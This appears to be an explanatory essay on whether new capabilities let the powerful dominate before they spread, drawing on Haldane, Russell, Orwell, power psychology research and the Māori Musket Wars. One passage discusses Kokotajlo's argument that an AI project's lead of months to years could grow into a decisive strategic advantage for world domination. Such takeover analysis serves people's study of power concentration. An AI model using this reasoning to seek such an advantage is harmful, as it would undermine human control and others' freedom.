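# Technology and domination: whether new capabilities spread faster than the powerful can misuse them

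## The dispute and the terms needed to judge it

The dispute is about whether new capabilities mostly strengthen the people who already hold power, or spread widely and soon enough for everyone else to resist. Firearms, the telegraph, broadcasting and artificial intelligence have each raised this question. On one view, governments, armies and large firms reach a new technique first because they have the money and staff to use it, and they use this advantage to control other people. On the other view, rivals learn of the technique and copy it before its first owners can do much with their monopoly. An exchange of 1923 and 1924 between the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the philosopher Bertrand Russell is a convenient place to begin, although Haldane's argument is not quite the one readers might expect.

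### Daedalus and Icarus

On 4 February 1923, Haldane, then Reader in Biochemistry at Cambridge, read a paper on the future of science to the Heretics, a university discussion club. The London firm Kegan Paul published it that November as *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (1923), and the American edition followed in April 1924. The book did so well that Kegan Paul built a series of over 100 short volumes on the idea, according to Oxford University Press' *To-Day and To-Morrow* (2019). *Daedalus* has a reputation for optimism, but the text only half supports it. Haldane opens with shellfire at a 1915 battle, and near the end he admits that nobody can tell whether man will survive his new powers.

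Haldane addressed the objection that man armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches. He replied that applied science tends to "magnify injustices until they become too intolerable to be borne", at which point the average man, whom prophets and poets had failed to move, puts an end to the evil. His main example was war. Idealists had preached the unity of mankind for centuries without result, but then chemists and engineers made war so destructive that governments had to set up the League of Nations. He thought it might take another world war or two to convince the majority. He also conceded that such a war might ruin the chance of world organisation for a couple of thousand years, a delay he thought negligible on a geologist's scale.

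He had a second example, from industry. As industries grow more interwoven, a stoppage in one paralyses a dozen others, so their leaders come to prefer steady production to maximum output. Capitalism itself might then hand key industries over to the workers in them, simply to reduce the number of strikes. (He allowed that the solution might be entirely different, even a return to feudalism.)

In both examples, Haldane expected people to free themselves because their condition becomes unbearable and they can still do something about it, not because technology spreads. His argument depends mostly on the second condition, since an injustice can go on getting worse if the invention that worsens it also takes away the means of protest. He had a reason to think workers would still be able to strike, since employers need them. His argument about war relied on everyone suffering, rulers included,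 and his evidence was the three-year-old League of Nations, which did not prevent the next world war.

Russell answered Haldane in a lecture series titled "Is Civilization Decaying?", held by the Fabian Society, a British socialist organisation, according to The New Atlantis' *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*. Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, wrote that long experience of statesmen and government had made him sceptical of Haldane's forecast. He feared that science would promote "the power of dominant groups" rather than make men happy. One reason was psychological, since he thought rivalry was a stronger motive than gain. The other was an argument about organisation that does not depend on the psychological claim.

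In the ancient empires, and in China until modern times, the governor of a distant province decided almost everything. A sovereign who disliked his decisions could only fight a civil war that he might lose. The telegraph, the telephone and wireless let the central government send orders at once, and railways and steamers let it send troops if anyone disobeyed. Control over opinion also became more centralised. Modern printing made one newspaper with a large circulation far cheaper than many small ones, so readers across the country got the same news. The state set the pattern of elementary schooling and trained the teachers. Rising productivity freed more labour for propaganda.

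To measure the change, Russell defined the intensity of organisation for one person as the proportion of that person's acts determined by the orders or advice of some group, and for a community as the average over its members. A miner works as his managers direct, strikes when his union decides to strike, votes for one of two or three men chosen by the parties, and sends his children to whatever school the state provides. A peasant who owns his land and cannot read does few of these things on anyone's instructions. The measure gives a democratic trade union and a secret police the same weight, so a high score does not by itself show domination. Russell did not equate the two. He believed that industrial society needed much more organisation than it had, and objected to the kind and purpose of the organisation that existed.

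Russell was gloomy about who would direct it. Shareholders own a railway company on paper, but they can't organise an adequate opposition, so the directors do as they like. Party leaders depend on persuasion, but they control the publicity. Russell expected governments to grow stronger for the next fifty years or so and to suit the men who controlled armaments and raw materials. He expected the forms of democracy to survive in the West because those same men could control education and the press.

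Russell also described how such control might become permanent. If one group came to control the whole world, its rule would at first be tyrannical, but once it had put down the first half-dozen revolts, the vanquished "would give up hope". Russell counted this as the one solid hope for civilisation. He thought rulers who felt secure would grow lazier and less cruel, and a more thorough democracy might follow. But in the last sentence of the book he wondered whether collapse would be preferable.

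The New Atlantis fairly objected to the limit Russell sets at the start, where he says he will set aside how science changes people's outlook and consider only how it helps them satisfy desires they already have. Someone reasoning within that limit will hardly notice science replacing old dominant groups with new ones. Russell also leaves out what the governed can do with the same inventions, since a rebel can send a telegram too. His argument still holds, because the rebel's telegram travels along a line that the government owns or can cut, but it then depends much more on who owns and runs the network than on who may use it.

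### Orwell's rule

George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the weekly *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, argues that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. Orwell admitted that the rule would have exceptions. He put tanks, battleships and bombing planes in the first group, and longbows, muskets, rifles and hand grenades in the second. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only so long as there is no answer to it, a condition that people who repeat the rule tend to leave out.

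He illustrated this with the history of the gun. Between the inventions of the flintlock and the percussion cap, the musket was fairly efficient and simple enough to make almost anywhere, which he thought made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle that followed was more complex, but scores of countries could make it, and it was cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgars, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. He thought every later development had favoured the state over the individual and the industrial country over the backward one, and he expected the atomic bomb to extend this trend.

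Orwell's rule concerns how expensive and difficult a weapon is to make. He did not say how long the first owner of a new weapon has before others match it, or how much the owner can achieve in that time. Two weapons of equal price might differ greatly in both respects.

### Terms

*Domination* here means control over other people that they cannot refuse, escape or remove by any ordinary means. Philosophers disagree about the details, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), they tend to share the idea of an unconstrained and unjust power to control the conditions in which others act. The definition used here leaves out injustice so that one can classify a case before judging it. It keeps the literature's points that domination comes in degrees and need not involve any act of force. The philosopher Philip Pettit and his school hold that a slaveholder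 who leaves his slaves alone still dominates them, because he could interfere whenever he chose.

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* takes up a difficulty with that second point. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, a mugger dominates anyone he corners, and the concept becomes too broad to be useful. The words "ordinary means" resolve most of this difficulty, because the mugger's hold lasts for minutes and his victim can afterwards go to the police. A victim robbed by the police lacks that recourse. The word "refuse" covers a different situation that nineteenth-century labour radicals described, in which a worker may leave any particular employer but cannot refuse to have one, because he owns no land or tools.

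*Capture* means that a group that already holds power takes control of a technology, or of most of its gains. Russell was predicting capture. It can happen without domination, because a rich firm may keep the profits of an invention without controlling anybody. An outsider can also come to dominate without capture by getting the technology first and displacing the old rulers.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology beyond its first holders. It has three degrees: people may use the technology, as the rebel uses the telegraph; own it, as Orwell's Tibetans owned rifles; or be able to make it, as almost any country could make muskets. People who argue about whether a technology "has spread" often have different degrees in mind. Someone who only uses a technology can lose it whenever the operator withdraws the service, and someone who owns it but cannot make it depends on suppliers for spare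 parts and ammunition.

Few technologies work alone. A technology's *complementary inputs* are the other things it needs to work at scale, such as money, factories, trained people, fuel and computer chips. Russell wrote that the art of war in his day consisted in possessing coal, iron and oil, and the industrial skill to work them. Overlooking such inputs can lead people to give a technology too much credit for an outcome. In the online reading group that Katja Grace (2014) introduced in *Superintelligence 7*, one participant cited the Spanish conquests in America as a case of a few hundred men using superior technology to defeat empires. Others replied that the victories owed much to epidemics and large numbers of local rebels.

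The remaining terms concern time. A *lead* is the time between one actor gaining a capability and its rivals or subjects gaining one good enough to resist with. Theirs can be a copy or a cheap countermeasure. *Conversion time* is how long the first holder needs to turn the capability into control over others. *Lock-in* is control that lasts after the technology behind it has spread, such as the obedience of Russell's vanquished peoples.

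### Comparing the lead with the conversion time

These terms let us apply the same test to every case. A first holder can dominate if the conversion time is shorter than the lead, and the domination lasts only if there is lock-in. The test is this report's own and does not come from Haldane, Russell or Orwell.

Suppose a state at the mouth of a great river builds the first armoured steamers. The towns upstream cannot stop them, and will need six years to get guns that can sink a steamer and crews who can fire them, so the state has a lead of six years. If it takes two years to put a garrison and a tax office in every town, it then has four years of control before the towns can resist. If it only collects taxes in that time, the garrisons leave when the guns arrive. If it disarms the towns, takes over the trade that would have brought them guns, and creates a class of local officials who owe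 it their positions, the towns may never get free of its control, which has then locked in.

Suppose conversion takes eight years, because the state must first build coaling stations along the banks and train pilots for unfamiliar waters. The towns have their guns two years before the work is done. By then the state may have subdued the nearest towns, but it can no longer subdue the rest. The state has the same steamers and the same lead in both versions, and only the complementary inputs differ.

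Real cases are less tidy, which affects how far to trust the result. The two quantities are not independent, because a state that takes the downstream towns early can stop guns from going upstream and so lengthen its lead. Conversion also has no single end date, since domination comes in degrees, and the first holder seldom knows how long its lead will last. Finally, the test covers what a first holder can do, not whether it wants to do it.

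The test also shows what each of the three writers left out. Russell's telegraph and railway shorten conversion, and his account of beaten rebels concerns lock-in, but he said little about the lead. Haldane in effect denied that unjust control locks in. Orwell's rule is somewhat weakened because cost affects both sides of the comparison. Expensive weapons take rivals longer to copy, which lengthens the lead, but the first owner must also pay for them and may need years to build enough to rule anyone.

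### Fast invention and fast diffusion

The speed at which new capabilities appear can rise without any rise in the speed at which each one spreads to other people. People who say that rapid change leaves the powerful too little time to misuse new capabilities often confuse the two. Suppose a leading firm releases a new machine every four years, and its competitors need three years to copy each one. The competitors are level with the firm for one year in every four. If the firm starts releasing a machine every year and copying still takes three, they never catch up and stay three machines behind, so faster invention has made their position worse. They would be better off if copying sped up too, or if someone other than the leading firm made the next invention and it rendered the old machines useless.

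The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a great power of the industrial era could have taken over the world if it had pulled 30 years ahead of the others. If AI brings change ten to a hundred times as fast, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. The calculation assumes that conversion accelerates along with everything else. Part of it may, but an occupying army still has to recruit officials and learn whom to trust, and faster laboratories do not obviously speed that up a hundredfold.

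His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* distinguishes a lead measured in ideas from a lead measured in clock time. DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for world domination. He compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

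The result is different when discoveries are public. Suppose the leading project is 90 ideas ahead and both projects draw almost everything new from published work. The follower needs three years to reach the leader's current position if published work supplies 30 ideas a year, but less than four months if it supplies 300. The lead is 90 ideas in both cases, but the faster rate leaves the leader a tenth as much time for conversion.

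## The human drive for power

A state with a ten-year lead in some weapon may be no danger to its neighbours if nobody in it wants to rule them. A prediction that a lead will end in domination is therefore also a prediction about what the people who hold it will want. The strong version is that people in general seek power over others, so nearly anyone with a lead would use it to dominate. The weak version is that enough people seek such power, and that they tend to reach high positions, whatever everyone else wants.

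The weak claim can hold even if very few people want power over others. Suppose that 5% of people badly want it, and that they are three times as likely as anyone else to win each promotion in a hierarchy, because they try harder and give up more for it. After four promotions, the ratio of these people to everyone else has risen from 5 to 95 to 405 to 95, so they make up about four in five of those at the top. Without that advantage, their share would stay at 5%. The weak claim therefore depends much more on how people rise than on how common the desire is.

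Both claims concern power over other people, which is only part of what people mean by wanting power. Russell, in *Power* (1938), separates people who want power as a means from people who want it for itself. Someone who loves his neighbour, for example, will want the power to make him happy. A politician who wants power as a means enters public life to get certain measures passed, while one who wants it for itself adopts whatever programme seems most likely to bring him personal success. The first may be as dangerous as the second, since he may be willing to force his cause on people who don't want it.

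### Fear and rivalry

In *Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes attributes to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He argues that some people hope for greater pleasures than they have had, but that even those who would be content with moderate power must keep acquiring more, because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have.

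Two farmers who each have enough land and no wish to rule anybody can still end up building private armies. One hires a few armed men in case of thieves, and the other, who cannot know what the men are for, hires a few more. No amount of strength makes either farmer safe, because, as Hobbes puts it, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger.

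This supports the strong claim only in part. Hobbes counts as power any means of getting what one will want later, including riches and friends, and a person can accumulate these without controlling anyone. The argument also applies only where nothing else protects what people have. The farmers could stop hiring if a court and a constable protected them both. Hobbes wanted a sovereign for this reason, but the sovereign's subjects would then live under a ruler whom nobody restrains.

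Fear drives Hobbes's farmers, but Russell described businessmen who enjoy competing. In *Icarus*, he claimed that rivalry motivates most well-to-do, energetic people more than love of money does. He compared business to football. If the object were to kick goals, two teams could combine, kick the ball over each goal in turn, and score far more than they do now. Nobody proposes this, because the object is to win. He thought an industry such as oil likewise tends to divide into two groups that cover the world between them. They would be richer if they merged, but merging "would take the zest out of life". In his account, ordinary citizens then support their own country's side like spectators at a match, seldom knowing what they are supporting.

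The football example shows that people can value winning above the thing they are nominally competing for. It explains business less well. Russell admitted that firms had already merged into national trusts despite the pleasure of rivalry, and he had to add that the rivalry was now between nations. Oil companies might also stay separate because they do not trust each other with their wells.

Russell also had a theory of why science would make an old motive more dangerous. Wolves need a fierce hunger because food is hard to get. Dogs inherited that hunger but get food easily, so they overeat. He thought the instincts of power and rivalry had likewise outlived the conditions that kept them in balance, but that too much fighting does more harm than overeating. On this account, the danger could have grown even if people are no more ambitious than they were in the stone age.

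In his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, Russell (1950) still placed rivalry above the desire for possessions, but now placed love of power above both. He called it especially the vice of energetic men, and said that its effects are therefore "out of all proportion to its frequency". This is almost exactly the weak claim. In *Power*, he had already given reasons to doubt the strong one. He wrote that the impulse to submit is as real and as common as the impulse to command, and comes from fear. Most people, he thought, do not feel competent to lead their group to victory, so they look for a captain and treat his triumphs as their own. This helps a would-be ruler a good deal, because he can recruit people who would never have tried to rule by themselves.

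### What psychologists have measured

The psychologists David McClelland and David Winter tried to measure the desire for power without asking people about it, since many would deny it or not recognise it in themselves. They showed people ambiguous pictures, asked for a short story about each, and counted the passages in which a character tries to influence, control or impress someone. McClelland and Richard Boyatzis (1982) scored stories that managers at AT&T had written early in their careers. The non-technical managers who had risen further eight and sixteen years later tended to combine a moderate or high need for power with self-restraint and little need for close relationships. Winter scored American presidents' inaugural addresses in a similar way and found that presidents who used more power imagery were more likely to take the country into war.

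The AT&T result bears on the part of the weak claim that most needs support, which is that people who want power rise. However, the result did not hold for technical managers. The scoring also treats a character's unrequested advice or help as a sign of wanting power, so a high scorer may want to dominate others or may only be meddlesome. The presidential result is harder still to interpret because presidents have speechwriters, so the scores may not reflect the presidents' own motives.

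In *Social Dominance Orientation*, Pratto, Sidanius and colleagues (1994) measured something closer to domination, which is how much a person wants some groups to stand above others. They gave a 14-item questionnaire to 1,952 students in California, in 13 samples. Half the items were in favor of inequality between groups and half were in favor of equality, and the students rated each from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). The equality items were reverse-scored, so higher scores mean more support for inequality and 4 is neutral. The sample averages ran from about 2.3 to 3.1.

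The typical student thus rejected group hierarchy, which counts against the strong claim, although students may have chosen answers they knew would sound decent. The differences between students were fairly stable. Twenty-five of them retook the test after three months, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. High scorers were less concerned for other people and more willing to support wars of dominance, but less willing to support humanitarian wars, so the scale measures more than a general liking for war.

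Pratto and colleagues also asked what work the students intended to do. In the largest sample, those who planned careers in law, law enforcement, politics or business averaged 2.88, against 2.28 for those heading for work such as counselling, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for men's higher scores. This fits the weak claim, but the gap is modest and the first group was still well below neutral. The students had only stated their plans, so the figures don't show who later reached top positions.

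In the same study, the scale had almost no correlation with two standard tests of personal dominance, which measure how forceful people are and how much they like to take charge. The average correlations were 0.03 and −0.006. Students who liked to take charge were no more likely than others to want their nation or race on top. People who make the weak claim often confuse wanting to be in charge with wanting to subjugate others. In *Social Dominance Orientation*, Ho, Sidanius and colleagues (2012) later divided the measure into a preference for dominance and a preference for inequality. They found that the preference for dominance better predicted aggressive attitudes in the Israeli–Palestinian setting.

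### What people do once they have power

None of these studies can distinguish people who seek power because they are ruthless from people who become ruthless once they have it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by assigning power at random, with real money at stake. They recruited 478 business students at a Swiss university, made 162 of them leaders, and let each leader set the pay for themselves and some anonymous followers in the same room, who had no say.

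By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 while the follower lost 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 while the follower lost 180. Some leaders had three followers, who shared the loss. Whenever a leader took points, followers lost a total of six for every five the leader gained.

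Bendahan and colleagues described the leader's choice with a simple model. Let *x* be how much the leader takes, *L* the leader's starting money and *l* the gain from each unit taken. Let *n* be the amount that people accept as justified, and *c(p)* the discomfort of each unit beyond it for a leader with power *p*. The leader's satisfaction is then

U(x) = L + lx − c(p) · max(x − n, 0).

The leader takes up to *n* without discomfort, and takes more than *n* only if *l* exceeds *c(p)*. The hypothesis that power corrupts is that *c(p)* falls as the leader's power, *p*, rises.

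The estimated probability that a leader would choose to take was 39% with one follower and three options, 61% with more followers, 59% with more options and 78% with both. In a second experiment, the researchers asked everyone beforehand what a responsible leader should do, and about 3% chose taking. They then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each. During these rounds, they first gave 72 of the leaders two more followers, and later a fourth option. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking, 47% of those with low power never took in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with high power. People who scored high on an honesty test took less at the beginning, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

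The experiment shows convincingly that leaders with more room to take will take more, but it is less clear whether power changed the leaders. A leader who chose at random would take one time in three with three options, and two times in four with four. Extra followers also reduced the harm to each one. In the second experiment, a single follower lost 60 points, while three followers lost 20 each. Most of the increase in that experiment came with the fourth option, which tripled the extra money on offer. The leaders may not have changed at all and may have been responding to the larger payoff, though the followers lose the money either way.

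The low-power leaders controlled only one stranger's pay, yet more than half of them also broke, at least once, a standard they had just set for themselves. This is some evidence for a strong claim about people's willingness to take advantage of others, but not for one about their desire to rule, because none of the leaders had campaigned for the job and none could lose it.

Other parts of this literature are weaker. Bendahan and colleagues criticised earlier experiments in which people only imagined or remembered having power, because participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to see and act accordingly. In the best-known failure, a study of "power posing" with 42 people, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap (2010) reported that those who held expansive postures for two minutes differed afterwards from those who held cramped ones in testosterone, the stress hormone cortisol, and willingness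 to take risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people and found no effect on hormones or risk-taking, although those in expansive postures still said they felt more powerful. Carney later said she no longer believed the effect was real.

This is a reason for caution about another of the Swiss results, that extra power increased taking more than twice as steeply in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. The researchers measured the hormone carefully, with several saliva samples, but the result rests on one group of students, of whom only 72 received extra power. Mead (2018) built on it to hypothesize that power corrupts people with high testosterone by making them more narcissistic, and in particular by making them feel entitled.

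### Bands without rulers

People who seek power over others often fail to get it, even in small societies without police or courts. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected accounts of foraging bands in which adults, or at least adult men, treat one another as equals and no one gives orders. In his account, some men do try to dominate, but the rest of the band stops them, at first with criticism and ridicule, then by ignoring their orders or moving away, and in the worst cases by killing them. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the group dominates anyone who tries to dominate it.

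The !Kung of the Kalahari, for example, disparage a hunter's kill, however large, so that success does not make him arrogant. They would hardly need this custom if nobody were inclined to arrogance. Boehm's evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that domination is inevitable than against the idea that the desire to dominate is widespread. He thought people have a tendency to dominate and an equally old tendency to resent being dominated.

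Among Boehm's foragers, as in Hobbes, the weakest can kill the strongest. This vulnerability leads Hobbes's individuals to accumulate power, but it makes trying to do so unwise for a forager, because the band can act together. A bully has to sleep, everyone has hunting weapons, and a few men can kill him at little risk. The band can also leave, because foragers carry little and own no fields. Such a band has all the ordinary means that domination, as defined earlier, takes away. Farmers with stored grain have lost some of them, and ridicule may not do much against a ruler a thousand miles away.

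### Competition without ambition

One explanation of why power accumulates does not depend on what people desire. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition can push societies towards whatever techniques and institutions make them strong, whether or not anyone likes the results. He called this mechanism military-economic adaptationism.

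In a hypothetical group of ten small states, nine want only to be left alone. The tenth builds railways and drafts its young men into an army. Some of its neighbours copy it out of fear, and it conquers some of those that do not. A century later, every surviving state has railways and conscripts. Most of their rulers disliked these changes, but a historian might easily conclude that they had loved power. Firms face similar pressure when customers and investors desert those that turn down a profitable technique. This process works even if nobody understands it, because competition eliminates those who choose otherwise.

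Hobbes's argument is similar, but his frightened man chooses to acquire more power, while competition can favor the powerful even if they got their power by luck. Both arguments explain Russell's oil companies about as well as the pleasure of winning does. They also give us reason not to infer motives from history, since competition and ambition produce the same record.

This explanation holds only where competition is severe enough to punish those who abstain from acquiring new capabilities, and a state behind an ocean or a firm with a monopoly can abstain for a long time. Competition also favours strength, which need not come from domination. A state that lets its engineers speak freely and pays its workers well may defeat one that terrorises them, in which case competition spreads freedom. The explanation therefore explains well why states and firms acquire new capabilities, but much less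 well how they use them on their own people.

### Which claim the prediction needs

The prediction that the powerful will misuse new technology depends on the weak claim, severe competition, or both. Competition would explain why someone builds the steamer or the bomb, and the weak claim would explain why the person in charge of it then uses it on others. The prediction does not depend on the strong claim, which is weakened by the students who rejected hierarchy and the foragers who enforced equality. The evidence for the weak claim is suggestive rather than strong, because nobody has followed a large group of people who want to dominate others and shown that they rise faster. The Swiss experiment partly fills this gap, because it suggests that ordinary people misuse power once they have it, in which case it matters less who rises. Even so, a ruler who wants to dominate needs supporters to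 carry out his orders.

The weak claim also makes it less certain that spreading a capability protects people. If one in twenty possible holders would use it to dominate others, a single holder is probably harmless, but ten independent holders have a 40% chance of including at least one who would. The others may be able to stop anyone who does, provided the capability is as good for defence as for attack.

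The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If the strong claim were true, looking for better rulers would be useless, and people would have to rely on dividing power and being able to act together against anyone who has too much of it. If only the weak claim is true, choosing leaders more carefully could help. But honest leaders in the Swiss experiment became corrupt too, so careful selection would not remove the need for rules. Similarly, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books argued that three American politicians whom a study had presented as uncorrupted by power had mostly worked under rules designed to neutralise its tendency to corrupt. Selection also depends on who does the selecting. Russell imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with benevolence, but he pointed out that the physiologists would have to inject themselves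 first, or they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by making soldiers fiercer.

If people seek power mainly out of fear, as Hobbes thought, they need some assurance that they can keep what they have without acquiring more. If they seek it because of competition, replacing the ruler or the chief executive achieves little, because a rival takes the place of anyone who holds back, so the competitors would have to restrain themselves together. Russell thought peace required at least an agreement among national industries to divide the world's markets and raw materials. He did not expect one from men so rich that they would risk enormous losses for the pleasure of rivalry.

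Competition would also end if one side won completely, but whether that is worth seeking depends on why people want power. If they seek it out of rivalry or fear, a winner with no rivals left can relax, as Russell expected in 1924 when he placed his hopes in a single world power. If they love power for its own sake, victory only gives them more of what they want. By 1950 Russell was saying that the experience of power greatly increases the love of it, and that the rulers of any autocracy grow more tyrannical with time.

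## Firearms in New Zealand and Africa

Between about 1807 and the 1840s, the Māori tribes of New Zealand fought a series of conflicts that historians usually call the Musket Wars. One tribe had many guns about ten years before most others, and no government controlled the trade. The tribes otherwise had much the same weapons and customs, so the wars show fairly clearly what a lead in firearms could do. In Africa at the end of the nineteenth century, European states had the newest weapons and tried to keep them from the people they intended to rule.

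### How Ngāpuhi got guns first

Ngāpuhi, the tribe with the lead, lived around the Bay of Islands in the far north. They owed their lead to European ships, which used this harbour more than any other in the country, rather than to any special skill with guns. Their first muskets did them little good. In 1807 or 1808, at Moremonui, the neighbouring Ngāti Whātua ambushed a Ngāpuhi force that had some muskets and beat it with hand weapons while the gunmen were reloading. A young Ngāpuhi leader, Hongi Hika, lost two brothers there and survived by hiding in a swamp. Later campaigns convinced him that muskets would work if he had enough of them, according to *Hongi Hika* by the historian Angela Ballara (1990).

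Hongi set out to make the harbour safe for foreigners. He visited Sydney in 1814 and took a new Christian mission under his protection, but the missionaries angered him by refusing to sell or even repair guns. Their presence reassured ships' crews, who did sell guns. According to Keane's *Musket wars*, one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs in 1820. The cheap guns that Birmingham made for this trade were worth five to ten shillings each. Also in 1820, Hongi sailed to England, where he helped a Cambridge professor compile a Māori dictionary and met George IV. On the way home he stopped in Sydney and exchanged most of his presents for 300 muskets, according to *Hongi Hika* on the government history site NZHistory. He kept a coat of mail, which later saved his life.

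*Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997) collects European visitors' estimates of the tribe's weapons. A war party of 800 men in 1818 carried 35 muskets. Visitors estimated that there were about 500 muskets at the Bay of Islands in 1820, and 1,000 to 2,000 a year later. These figures are guesses, but the build-up was almost certainly fast.

Ngāpuhi relied on the labour of captives to buy many of their muskets. In 1818 Hongi's forces destroyed 50 villages along the east coast and brought home some 2,000 people, and the raids of 1821 brought about 2,000 more. The captives grew potatoes and dressed flax, which Ngāpuhi sold to ships for more muskets. This made it easier to take more captives. Some of Hongi's own people reportedly starved while others were selling food to the ships.

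### The raids and the end of the lead

At first the guns worked mainly by causing panic. Bentley quotes a Ngāpuhi warrior who joined a raid to Cook Strait in 1819 with a party that had four guns. The defenders' best men climbed the towers of their fort to throw stones, as they would against any attacker, and the raiders' marksmen shot them. The other defenders had never encountered a gun and thought the noise and smoke were the work of a god.

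This did not last. In 1821 Hongi attacked Ngāti Pāoa near modern Auckland. They had about 100 muskets to his 1,000, but they charged his line and drove it back. Te Arawa did the same at Rotorua in 1823 with, reputedly, a single musket. Hongi recovered both times by using a traditional wedge formation. His men could step out of it to fire at close range and retreat into it when the enemy charged. The trade muskets were inaccurate and often misfired, so he needed these tactics to make them effective. He also needed a large force, which he raised by persuading the leaders of many Ngāpuhi communities to march together.

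His campaigns reached Waikato in 1822, and in 1825 he beat Ngāti Whātua at Te Ika-a-ranganui. Te Ara, the national encyclopedia, puts the invading force at 500, all with muskets, against more than 1,000 defenders. Hongi had now largely avenged Moremonui, but his son had died in the battle, so he pursued the survivors.

Ballara writes that in all these years Hongi made no effort to occupy the land of the people he defeated. His war parties dominated the captives they took home, but they left no garrisons and levied no regular tribute. Hongi's lead lasted long enough for him to have tried to rule other tribes, but he wanted revenge and standing, the usual aims of Māori warfare. His army was an alliance of communities that each followed its own leaders, though some missionaries liked to imagine him as a Māori king. After he died of a musket wound in 1828, nobody else could assemble that alliance.

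By then his rivals were buying guns too. The whalers and Sydney merchants who supplied Ngāpuhi had no reason to supply only them, and the flax trade drew ships to other coasts. Te Rauparaha, a chief of Ngāti Toa, had a large trading station on Kāpiti Island, near the southern end of the North Island. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022) uses cargo lists in Sydney newspapers to show that merchants exported over 18,000 muskets to New Zealand during the 1830s. Competition among sellers had already flooded other Pacific markets. Bentley cites a captain who complained in 1817 that a musket had once bought a ton of sandalwood in the Marquesas Islands, but the Americans had since sold so many there that nobody wanted his.

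The other tribes also rebuilt their forts to counter muskets. A light outer fence slowed the attackers while the defenders fired at them from a trench behind a stronger inner fence. Later builders hung up bundles of green flax to deaden the shot. Waikato and Hauraki tribes defeated a Ngāpuhi war party in 1828, others beat a second in 1831, and Waikato repulsed an invasion in 1832. If Ngāpuhi's advantage began with the raids of 1818, it therefore lasted about ten years. Te Papa, the national museum, dates uneasy truces to around 1830, when almost every tribe had muskets. The tribes could not make the guns themselves and still relied on Europeans for powder and lead.

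### What the wars left behind

Nobody counted the dead, but Keane and Bentley both estimate around 20,000, and Keane's figure includes people who died from indirect causes such as hunger. NZHistory suggests a population of perhaps 100,000 at the time. Some early writers claimed 60,000 to 80,000 deaths, but Ballara considers such figures exaggerated. In her book *Taua*, she reduces the toll of one battle in the South Island from more than 1,400 to between 300 and 500, and that of another from 1,000 to 60. For Te Ika-a-ranganui, some accounts give 1,000 Ngāti Whātua deaths, while Hongi himself said 100.

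The losses of land lasted longest, and Ngāpuhi did not gain the most from them. Hongi's raids put pressure on tribes further south, who in turn attacked or displaced their own neighbours. Waikato drove Ngāti Toa from their home harbour in 1821. Ngāti Toa then moved south, took Kāpiti, and with their allies conquered much of the South Island. Their conquests there ended once the people they were attacking also had muskets. In 1835 two tribes from the same alliance invaded the Chatham Islands, where the Moriori had no guns and a custom against killing. The invaders killed several hundred Moriori and enslaved most of the others for decades.

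These gains might have been temporary if the tribes had gone on fighting on equal terms. But in 1840 many chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain, and the colonial Native Land Court later ruled that tribal boundaries would stay as they were in that year. An outside power thus fully locked in boundaries that partly reflected which tribes had bought muskets first. In 1870 the court awarded nearly all the land of the Chathams to the invaders.

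Britain had also made most of the guns. NZHistory's *End of the wars* lists British unease about the traders' part in the fighting among the reasons for colonising New Zealand, and Bentley argues that the migrations had left large areas empty, which settlers could then occupy. There is little sign that anyone in London planned this. Māori had also learned from the arms race how to fight riflemen, and in 1845 the defenders of a fort at Ōhaeawai beat back a British assault, inflicting heavy losses. Britain later sent far larger armies, and the colonial government confiscated huge areas of Māori land.

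### Whether muskets caused the wars

Ballara objects to the name "Musket Wars". According to Rawiri Taonui's review of her book *Taua* in *New Zealand Books*, she argues that Māori already went to war as a last resort when one group had wronged another and peacemaking failed. In her view, most of these conflicts grew out of older quarrels and would have happened anyway, and tribes had sent expeditions over long distances before they had guns. Muskets made the fighting more destructive, but by less than writers have supposed. She and the historian James Belich give more weight to the potato. Men had to grow the traditional sweet potato themselves, for ritual reasons, but women and slaves could grow ordinary potatoes. This left the men free to fight and gave them food to carry on the march.

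There is good evidence that custom governed how people used the guns. In 1819 two branches of Ngāpuhi had muskets but fought each other with traditional weapons, because they were close relatives and wanted to avoid many deaths. Taonui replies that Ballara may underrate the effect of muskets when only one side had them, and that Māori would hardly have paid such high prices for a weapon that made little difference.

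Both can be right because they explain different things. Old quarrels explain why the tribes fought, but not why Ngāpuhi won so regularly between 1818 and 1825 and so seldom afterwards. Potatoes don't explain this either, since other tribes could grow them too. The wars might have ended for reasons other than a balance of weapons, including exhaustion, European diseases and the growing influence of missionaries.

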